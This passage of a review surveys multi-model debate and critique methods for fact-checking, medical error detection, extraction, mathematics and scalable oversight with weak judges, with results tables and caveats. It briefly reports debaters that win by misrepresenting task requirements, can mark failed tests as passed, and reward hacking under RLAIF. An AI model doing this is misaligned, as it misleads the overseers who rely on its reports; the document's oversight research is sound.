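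Another model scored each explanation in two ways. For faithfulness, it split the explanation into separate statements and decided whether the retrieved documents supported each one:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

To score answer relevance, the model read the response and wrote several questions that the response might be answering. A program then measured how similar each question was in meaning to the original claim and averaged the results.

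The debate could end early only if both debaters gave the same verdict and both explanations scored at least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise each debater read the other's answer, rewrote its search query and tried again. After three rounds a judge decided, using the history of the debate and each debater's average scores.

Faithfulness loosely checks whether the documents support the explanation. If they support four statements out of five, the explanation scores 0.8 and passes, even when the verdict depends on the fifth. Answer relevance measures whether the response stays on the subject of the claim, not whether the documents do. Neither score tests whether a document is true, so an explanation that accurately repeats a false web page can score 1 for faithfulness.

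Two of the paper's examples show these limits. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott's career, early searches returned genuine statistics, but only for single seasons. A rewritten query for his career total of runs batted in found the figure, 1,860. For a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, the web search found that the chief had recently died, which suggested the claim should be labelled "refuted". The benchmark's official answer was still "supported" because it dated from before the death.

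Jeong and colleagues varied which debaters had documents. They used GPT-4o-mini and 200 claims from each of four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Sources for the two debaters | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web and none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia and none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
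| Web and web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia and web | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Giving debaters documents raised average accuracy by up to 19 points. Giving Wikipedia to only one debater produced most of the gain from giving it to two, but giving web search to only one produced less than a third of the gain from giving it to two. Using two different sources worked better than using the same source twice, probably because two searches of one collection tend to return the same documents and miss the same facts.

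The scoring rule added less. Accuracy was higher with it on all four benchmarks, but by at most 4.5 points (nine of 200 claims, on FAVIQ), and each benchmark result is uncertain by about six points either way. Rewriting the queries added between 0 and 2.5 points.

Tool-MAD's closest rival was MADKE, a debate system that retrieves documents once, before the discussion starts. With GPT-4o-mini, MADKE averaged 68.0%, against 71.0% for Tool-MAD and 52.9% for a debate with no retrieval. With Llama-3.3-70B, MADKE averaged 56.5%, far below Tool-MAD's 74.0% and also below the 58.4% the model scored on its own. The value of retrieved evidence apparently depends on how well the model handles it.

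### Documents that both sides share

DebateCV, the system in *Debating Truth*, gives two debaters the same documents and has one argue that a claim is true and the other that it is false. A moderator summarises each round, stops the debate when the arguments no longer change, and then gives a verdict of supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. No program checks the debaters' statements against the documents, so only the opponent and the moderator can catch a statement that the documents don't support.

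An opponent with access to the same documents can expose a faulty inference even when the evidence exists, is true and is relevant. One claim stated that New Zealand's abortion law does not mandate medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted it because parliament had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. In the debate, one debater used the rejection as evidence for the claim. The other pointed out that the law already contained the duty and that parliament had rejected the amendments as redundant. The moderator judged the claim refuted.

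He and colleagues tested the system on 500 real claims under three conditions. The debaters had the documents that human fact-checkers had used, documents from an automatic search, or no documents. In the untrained version, GPT-4o was the moderator and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini played both debaters.

| System | Fact-checkers' documents | Retrieved documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
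| Cooperating GPT-4o models | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate, GPT-4o as moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| One Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the task | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Debate, trained Llama-3.1-8B as moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

In the untrained debate, retrieved documents added about 16 points to accuracy, and the fact-checkers' own documents added another 18. The adversarial format added very little, since models that cooperated on the same documents scored within a point of those that debated in all three conditions.

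The trained moderator was right on 65.0% of claims even when the debaters had no documents. It may have learned which verdicts are common among claims of this kind, or relied on facts the debaters had learned in training. Either way, high accuracy from such a moderator is weak evidence that it weighs documents well.

Assigning one debater to each side also means that both sides always have something to present, which an untrained moderator may mistake for balanced evidence. With retrieved documents and Llama-3.1-8B as moderator, the rate of wrong "conflicting evidence" verdicts was 26.2%, compared with 12.6% for a single model without debate. Training the moderator on synthetic debates reduced the rate to 1.5%.

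### A judge who cannot see the case

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) limits what the judge sees. The task is to find clinical notes in which someone has replaced a medical term with a plausible but wrong one, such as "atrial flutter" for "atrial fibrillation". Two models act as experts. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD, a consumer health site. An expert that flags a note must name the wrong term and the right one, and explain the clinical consequences, referring to its passages. If the experts disagree about the verdict or the terms, each replies to the other.

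The judge reads the arguments and up to ten passages from the two sites, but not the clinical note. This is meant to make it decide on the evidence rather than on its own view of the note. The note still influences the judge indirectly, because the system uses both the note and the experts' claims to search for the judge's passages. With passages from both sites, the judge can check each expert's argument against the source the other expert used.

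The system then applies fixed rules to the judge's verdict. If neither expert has named both a wrong term and its replacement, the system clears the note, whatever the judge decided. If both experts have flagged the note and named such a pair, the system flags it even when the judge disagrees. The first rule is an evidence requirement, because an accusation without a specific correction has no effect. The second makes agreement between the experts decisive because they worked from different sources.

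None of the rules checks that the supposedly wrong term appears in the note. The judge cannot check this either, so an expert that misreads the note may go uncorrected. A simple text search would provide this check.

The test set had 597 notes, 311 of which contained an error. These are the results for GPT-4o with no worked examples in the prompt.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
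| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 58.63% | 60.74% | 58.20% |
| Debate without retrieval | 55.28% | 54.44% | 86.82% |
| BLUEmed | 67.67% | 72.01% | 62.05% |

Without documents, the debaters flagged most notes, and their accuracy was only slightly above the 52% a system would get by flagging every note. BLUEmed was 12 points more accurate, which You and colleagues attribute to the retrieved evidence. The fixed rules may also have contributed, since most of them can only clear a flagged note, which tends to raise precision and lower recall. The paper reports no version with retrieval but without these rules. It also reports none in which the judge could read the note, so the effect of hiding the note is unknown.

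The gain also depended on the model. The same system reached only 59.57% with the newer GPT-5.2, and the smallest open model scored below 50%.

### Attacks on a ground or a warrant

Debaters who agree on the text may still disagree about what it shows. *SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes debaters state the text and their inference from it separately. The system extracts names and relations from sentences, and a debate starts when models give the same name different labels, such as "organisation" and "person" for "Amazon".

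Each side sets out its argument in a format based on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is the label, the ground is the evidence in the sentence, and the warrant explains why that evidence supports the label. The format also includes further backing and a possible objection. An opponent may attack only the ground or the warrant, but does not have to supply a ground and a warrant for its own attack, so the defender has a heavier burden than the critic.

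A separate model, the evidence scorer, rates from 0 to 1 how well the sentence and the definition of the label support a piece of text. The system uses it to compare each attack with the part of the argument under attack:

attack strength = σ(γ × [score of the attack − score of the attacked part])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and γ sets how sharply the strength responds to a difference in scores. With γ = 5, an attack that scores 0.8 against a ground that scores 0.4 has a strength of σ(2) = 0.88. With the scores reversed, the strength is 0.12. An attack that scores the same as its target has a strength of 0.5, so it still weakens the target somewhat.

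The system keeps two running totals for each label, one for support and one for refutation, and its confidence in the label is support / (support + refutation). For example, a label might start with 2.8 for support and 1.2 for refutation, which gives a confidence of 0.70. In the first round, the opponent attacks both the ground and the warrant with a strength of 0.88. The refutation total rises by 0.88 to 2.08, and the support total rises by the remaining 0.12 to 2.92. Confidence falls to 2.92/5.00, or 0.58. The attacked parts also lose weight in later rounds, and the system eventually discards any part that has lost too much weight. The debate stops when one label is clearly ahead or the confidence values have settled.

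This design tests support more directly than a quotation match does, but almost everything depends on one scorer. It sets the starting confidence and the strength of every attack, and it determines the winner if the debate reaches its last round without a result. Only the two labels it scores highest enter the debate, so a correct label with a poorly written argument may be left out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's errors can carry through to the final confidence.

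Using GPT-3.5 Turbo, they tested the debate's contribution by removing the whole debate module. The scores below are F1 for the extracted items, with credit for partly correct boundaries. They are for the version that sends every sentence to specialised models.

| Benchmark and task | With debate | Without debate |
|---|---|---|
| SciERC, names | 46.75 | 45.86 |
| CrossRE, relations | 15.73 | 13.22 |
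| CoNLL04, names and relations | 59.43 | 54.13 |
| NYT, names and relations | 29.65 | 24.24 |

The debate improved results in all four cases, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. No experiment kept the debate and removed only the scorer or the argument format, so the gain may come from any part of the module. The complete system also beat CrossAgentIE, an earlier system in which specialised models debate, averaging 57.32 against 45.95 across five name-extraction benchmarks, but the two designs differ in several other ways.

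### The first faulty step

In mathematics, a critic can point to a line of working. *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tells each critic to find the first incorrect step in another model's solution, correct only that step, and report no error if it finds none. The critic must also ignore whether the other answer matches its own. Asking for the first faulty step makes the criticism easier to check, since later steps may be wrong only because they inherit the mistake.

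The paper works through an accounting question. A company starts the year with stock worth $30,000, buys $87,500 more and has net sales of $102,000, with a gross profit of 40% of sales. The goods it sold therefore cost 60% of $102,000, or $61,200, and the stock left at the end is worth $117,500 − $61,200 = $56,300. One of the five models made an unnecessary adjustment and got about $52,500. A critic identified the adjustment as the error and gave the correct cost of goods sold, $61,200. Another model had calculated $56,300 but chosen the wrong option letter, and its critic pointed this out. After one round, all five models gave the right answer.

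The rule controls only the form of the critique. A critic that misread the 40% as a markup on cost could have named the sound step, 60% of $102,000, as the first error and "corrected" it to 102,000/1.4, or about $72,857. That critique would meet every formal requirement. Only the model that receives a critique checks it, and that model must give a reason for accepting or rejecting it. A solution may also be wrong because it leaves something out, and then there may be no incorrect step to name.

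PEAR's main innovation is a program that decides which models criticise which. It favours criticism from confident models to uncertain ones that gave a different answer. Averaged over six models and four benchmarks, PEAR answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 62.0% when every model criticised every other. These tests used samples of 100 or 200 questions, but PEAR also beat the best fixed arrangement by 0.8 to 3.9 points when two of the models were tested on the full versions of two benchmarks.

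Feng and colleagues tested removing parts of the program that assigns critics, but they never removed the instruction to name the first faulty step, so the effect of that instruction is unknown. When the program assigned critics, 9.6% of the open models' updates that began with a right answer still ended with a wrong one, compared with 11.8% when every model criticised every other.

### Decisive tests

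Besides requiring quotes, ColMAD's prompt instructs each debater to propose two to four tests that would settle the question, apply each test to both sides, and mark the results as pass or fail. Each debater must also state the other side's strongest correct point.

Suppose GPT-4 is told to write a maths problem with a whole-number answer, and the answer to its problem is 7.5. "Is the answer a whole number?" is a decisive test, because a failure proves that the response contains an error. Such a test addresses relevance better than a quotation does, since the critic has to explain in advance how the result would change the verdict. But the debater chooses and marks the tests itself. The program matches quotations but does not run the tests, so a debater can mark a failed test as passed. In code and logic tasks, the judge can work through a counterexample independently.

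The ablations described earlier removed the quotation check, the stated confidence and the self-audit, but none isolated the tests. Chen and colleagues do have evidence about the protocol as a whole, from an independent rater who assessed the debaters' claims in disputed cases. ColMAD had the largest share of claims that the rater judged to be supported, while debaters whose only goal was to win had the largest share of contradicted claims. These debaters often misrepresented what the task required, which a quotation check does not catch if the debater quotes the requirement accurately but misinterprets it.

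The researchers also compared the errors the debaters found in the maths problems with those human annotators had marked. With Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, ColMAD identified 44.1% of the errors in whole-number format, compared with 38.2% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and 28.6% of the cases of missing content, compared with 14.3%. It did no better than DeepSeek-R1 alone in the other three categories, and it found at most 58.3% of the errors in any category. Yet its F2 on the same problems was 90.13. The judge often ruled correctly that a response contained an error even though the debate had not identified the error the annotators found.

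## When does a critique help a judge?

A critique helps a judge if it corrects wrong verdicts without overturning right ones. Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques do this for judges weaker than the models they assess. Their judges could read the whole problem, so a critic could help only by pointing out something the judge had missed.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In these debates, the proposer and the critic are copies of the same model, and the judge is a smaller or older model from the same family. The critic first agrees or disagrees with the proposer's answer and gives its reasons. Two rounds of speeches follow, in which both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds.

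The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because these tasks have definite answers, the researchers could mark every verdict as right or wrong.

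They used five pairings of models. In each, the debater could solve more of the problems alone than the judge could.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| ARC | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
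| ARC | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

To find out which part of a debate matters, the researchers varied what the judge read:

- Answer only: the problem and the proposer's answer.
- Answer and critique: the same, plus the critic's opening statement.
- Consultancy: the answer, plus the proposer's speeches in its defence.
- Full debate: the answer, the critique and both sides' speeches.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

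The macro-F1 scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026).

| Pairing | Answer only | Answer and critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, ARC | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, ARC | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
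| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by about 14 points with the larger Qwen models and with Gemini, and by about 16 with Opus. Each ARC gain could plausibly be as low as 6 points or above 20, because there were only 120 puzzles. The other two pairings showed no measurable gain, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points.

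Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. With the larger Qwen models, false acceptances fell from 16.0% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.7% under debate. About 26% of the proposer's answers were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly three in five of the wrong answers under consultancy and one in three under debate. False acceptances fell by 10.0 percentage points with Gemini and 9.2 with Opus. False rejections changed by less than two points in all three pairings.

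Consultancy had a mixed effect on Opus 4.5's verdicts on the ARC puzzles. When the model read only the answer, 21.0% of its verdicts were false rejections, often because it had worked out a slightly wrong rule itself. Reading the proposer's speeches reduced false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%, because a clear explanation also makes a wrong rule look plausible. In full debate, false rejections were 0.8% and false acceptances were 18.5%.

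The extra text alone does not explain the gain from debate. When the researchers added a second, independent consultant on the programming problems, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen models, which could be due to chance, and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges with more evenly balanced verdicts. Judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, so debate might score higher even if its verdicts were no better informed. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the scores of random judges that accepted answers at the same rates as the actual judges. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen models, the random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, while the observed difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy was also higher in debate than in consultancy,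 by 7.6 points in that pairing and by about 11 in each ARC pairing.

### Two conditions for a useful critique

Elasky and colleagues propose that a debate helps only if it meets two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the answer. The judge must also check the critique's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

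They compare critic and judge by macro-F1, but simple error rates show the same split. The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts that involved some checking of its own, such as tracing a program on an input.

| Pairing | Critic wrong | Judge wrong, answer only | Judge wrong, with critique | Judge checks, answer only | Judge checks, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
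| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 10.7% | 21.7% | 11.3% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 9.1% | 24.2% | 9.2% | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 21.9% | 37.0% | 20.0% | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 20.3% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 23.7% | 25.1% | 22.6% | 61% | 25% |

A critique helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at checking answers. In the three pairings where critiques helped, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge did alone, and the judge's error rate fell to about the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic was wrong more often than its judge, and its critiques did not help. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone does not explain why only some pairings improved.

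One programming problem shows how a critique can work. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure with a single root, from n nodes. Each node's count is the number of nodes below it plus one for itself, and the counts must add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. But the root's count is n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a count of at least 1, so the smallest possible total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

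When the judge read only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the lower bound. The judge rederived the bound and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which the program would accept even though the smallest possible total is 5. It then correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed to check a similar objection. A program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input as the problem. The judge wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, but the code had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

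### How far five pairings can support the explanation

Three pairings met both conditions and two met neither, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition is necessary. The three that gained were also the most capable, and general ability might explain both the good critics and the careful judges. A better test would pair a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself.

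The second condition is also open to doubt, because a judge could improve by copying a better critic without checking anything. The later post has some evidence of copying. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 with gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 with the smaller Qwen models. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would lower the judge's recall without any copying. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge largely accepting it without checking.

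The measurements of checking are also uncertain. Only Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and no person tested its labels. The drop from 67% to 16% is too large to be sampling error, but it could partly reflect how Claude Opus interpreted the judges' replies. Judges can also make mistakes when they check. In one case, both debaters correctly endorsed a working program, but the judge rejected it for an indexing bug that one line of the code explicitly prevented.

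The first condition has better support, from an experiment that changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the debates between the larger Qwen models but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. Consultancy improved from 0.692 to 0.805, while debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This fits the explanation that a critic adds less when the judge can find the same errors alone.

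Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. When these and two related instructions were removed, the 35B judge did better under consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it produced more badly formatted verdicts.

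The results also depend on reliable marking. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges who read a debate accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% when they read only the answer. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which marked reasonable programs as wrong. An automated review found possible problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. When a reasonable program is marked wrong, a sound argument can lead the judge to a verdict that the benchmark counts as an error.

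### One critique does most of the work

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in the three pairings where critique helped the judge. Judges that read only the answer and the opening critique gave the same verdict as judges that read the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were within chance. Debates could therefore end after the opening critique and use less compute.

With the smaller Qwen models, rebuttals changed some verdicts without making the judge more accurate. Of 988 verdicts, 104 changed from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, so the extra speeches mainly made the judge more likely to accept.

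A weaker judge may need more help when debaters train against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for convincing a judge on mathematics problems. A rebuttal from the proposer gave no advantage with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. Elasky and colleagues trained no debaters, so their result applies only to debates between models not trained to debate.

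### Mathematics weakens the comparison with consultancy

In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues left out mathematics because models often reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, so a critic could find a real mistake and still lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning on recently released olympiad problems, so memorised answers did not fully explain the pattern.

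The June 2026 version adds three mathematics benchmarks, with between 721 and 745 problems for each pairing. These are the macro-F1 scores.

| Pairing | Answer only | Answer and critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

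Elasky and colleagues count the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. But in all three pairings, judges did worse with consultancy than with the answer alone, so part of debate's advantage comes from avoiding the harm of one-sided speeches. With gpt-oss, debate did no better than the answer alone. With the larger Qwen models, debate's gain was 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the answer alone. Debate raised plain accuracy in that pairing by only 2.5 points over consultancy.

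The choice of baseline matters much less for the earlier tasks. In the three pairings that gained on code and ARC, full debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

Earlier studies, such as Khan and colleagues' experiment with quotations from a hidden story, found larger benefits when the judge could not see the source. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether such gains carry over to other tasks. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. The other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, had no hidden material.

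Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and four models of different strength acted as judges. When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided. All four did best when they could read the article, so debate recovered only part of the withheld information.

On the visible text tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate than when they answered directly. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

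Hiding the text from the judge deliberately gives the debaters an advantage, because they can look up facts the judge has to guess at. Even one relevant quotation can supply what the judge lacks. When the judge can see everything, it already has the facts, and a critic can add only better reasoning. Much of the gain in the hidden-text experiments therefore reflects how well debaters pass on information.

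An opponent also makes it harder to hide part of the text, because a second debater with the same text can quote the missing passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the model instead argued for the answer it had chosen itself, judges under consultancy usually accepted that answer, right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. Elasky and colleagues' critics may have avoided this loss of right answers because they were free to agree.

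Letting debaters concede can help on visible problems too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models to find the exact point where they disagreed and let each adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with a standard debate in which neither side could change position. When the two models agree, however, the judge usually accepts their answer, so the method offers little protection against a mistake they share. It also assumes that both models argue honestly.

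### Human judges

Human judges often start with their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Each gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which argued from supplied sources. In debate, one copy of the model defended the claim and another attacked it. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned verdict, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could question the models in both formats.

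| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for participants with mainstream views and for sceptical participants. Its advantage over consultancy was clear in the mainstream group, but the 4.7-point difference in the sceptical group could be due to chance. In the mainstream group, participants switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

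Average accuracy under consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and exceed it if the consultant were right more often. This estimate is rough, because a consultant that chose its own position would make most of its mistakes on the harder claims. But it suggests that debate is most useful when the judge has no reason to trust a single adviser.

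Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Someone who always gave 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence was only slightly more accurate than this uninformative baseline after debate, and less accurate than it after consultancy.

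Model judges can match the average accuracy of people without making the same judgments. After reading the debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges, but it agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges this accurate would agree 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Testing only on model judges would therefore miss many of the cases where debate misleads a person.

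*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between people and models in a larger experiment. In it, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing the cases. The researchers chose participants so that about half held a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy. Many people were still wrong after the debate, when accuracy was only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

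The model judges in that study had much less room to improve. Without any instruction about what to believe, the five commercial models were right 85–93% of the time before the debate. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

Carro and colleagues also told models to hold false beliefs to make them more like the misinformed participants. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% after. A model that keeps an assigned belief may just be following its instructions, so this result is weak evidence about how it would respond to arguments against a belief of its own.

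## What happens when an answer must be positively confirmed?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped judges mainly by exposing wrong answers that the judges would otherwise have accepted. An acceptance gate can similarly accept any answer in which nobody finds a fault, but that answer may still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for research in economic theory, points out that when a single verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that those particular attempts failed. A stricter gate accepts an answer only if someone confirms it.

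### Two acceptance rules

Suppose five checkers examine an answer independently, and each reports that it is confirmed, refuted or undecided. Under "accept unless refuted", the gate rejects the answer only if at least three checkers refute it. Under "accept only if confirmed", the gate accepts the answer only if at least three confirm it. These made-up probabilities describe each checker:

| | Confirms | Refutes | Undecided |
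|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If each checker gives a certain verdict with probability x, the chance that at least three of the five give it is

10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

With x = 0.4, a wrong answer has a 32% chance of receiving three or more refutations, so the "unless refuted" rule accepts it 68% of the time. With x = 0.2, it has only a 6% chance of receiving three or more confirmations.

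| | Accept unless refuted | Accept only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 99% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 68% | 6% |

The two rules give different results only because some checkers are undecided. If every checker had to confirm or refute, fewer than three refutations would mean at least three confirmations, and the rules would be the same. An undecided verdict has the same effect as a confirmation under "unless refuted" and as a refutation under "only if confirmed".

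Now apply both rules to 100 answers, of which 30 are right. "Unless refuted" accepts about 30 right answers and 48 wrong ones, a precision of 38%. "Only if confirmed" accepts about 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, a precision of 83%. The general relation, which *Odds Law* (2026) uses to analyse chains of verifiers, is

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before the gate × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

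The ratio in brackets is about 1.5 for "unless refuted" and 11.8 for "only if confirmed". A gate with a ratio of 1 adds nothing, however many answers it rejects. The calculation assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently, but copies of one model often don't.

### When one objection is enough

"Accept unless refuted" can also be strict if one refutation is enough to reject an answer. In the example, the gate would then accept 8% of wrong answers (0.6⁵) and 59% of right ones (0.9⁵). *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on mathematical proofs. A model checked the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and the system rejected the proof as soon as any check found an error.

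GPT-5-mini was tested on 1,000 olympiad-level solutions graded by people. With a single check, it accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions and rejected about 66% of the wrong ones. With up to seven checks and the one-objection rule, it accepted 85.0% of the correct solutions and rejected 81.6% of the wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks barely helped. If most checks miss a subtle error, the majority vote accepts the solution even when one check finds the error.

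Some apparent false rejections were correct. The researchers examined 20 solutions that GPT-5 had rejected and the human graders had passed. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Another nine contained minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the remaining two were groundless. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were groundless. A rule that rejects a solution on any single objection therefore needs a checker whose objections are usually right.

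### Five roles and three confirmations

AEGIS-D, a debate system for checking answers to competition mathematics problems, uses the "only if confirmed" rule. Sun, Xu and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026 in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, since the figures match and the papers share two authors. VeRA is a method for turning competition problems into programs that generate new problems with computed answers. Its developers wanted to know whether a debate could judge answers more reliably than a single model.

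The test used 195 candidate answers to 58 hard problems. Each problem had one right candidate and two or three wrong ones, which made 58 right answers and 137 wrong ones. Five agents examined each candidate, and each had a different task:

- check the algebra and formal consistency
- check that the theorems used really apply
- solve the problem independently
- check boundary cases and claims that a value is the best possible
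- cross-check the result with numbers or symbolic calculation

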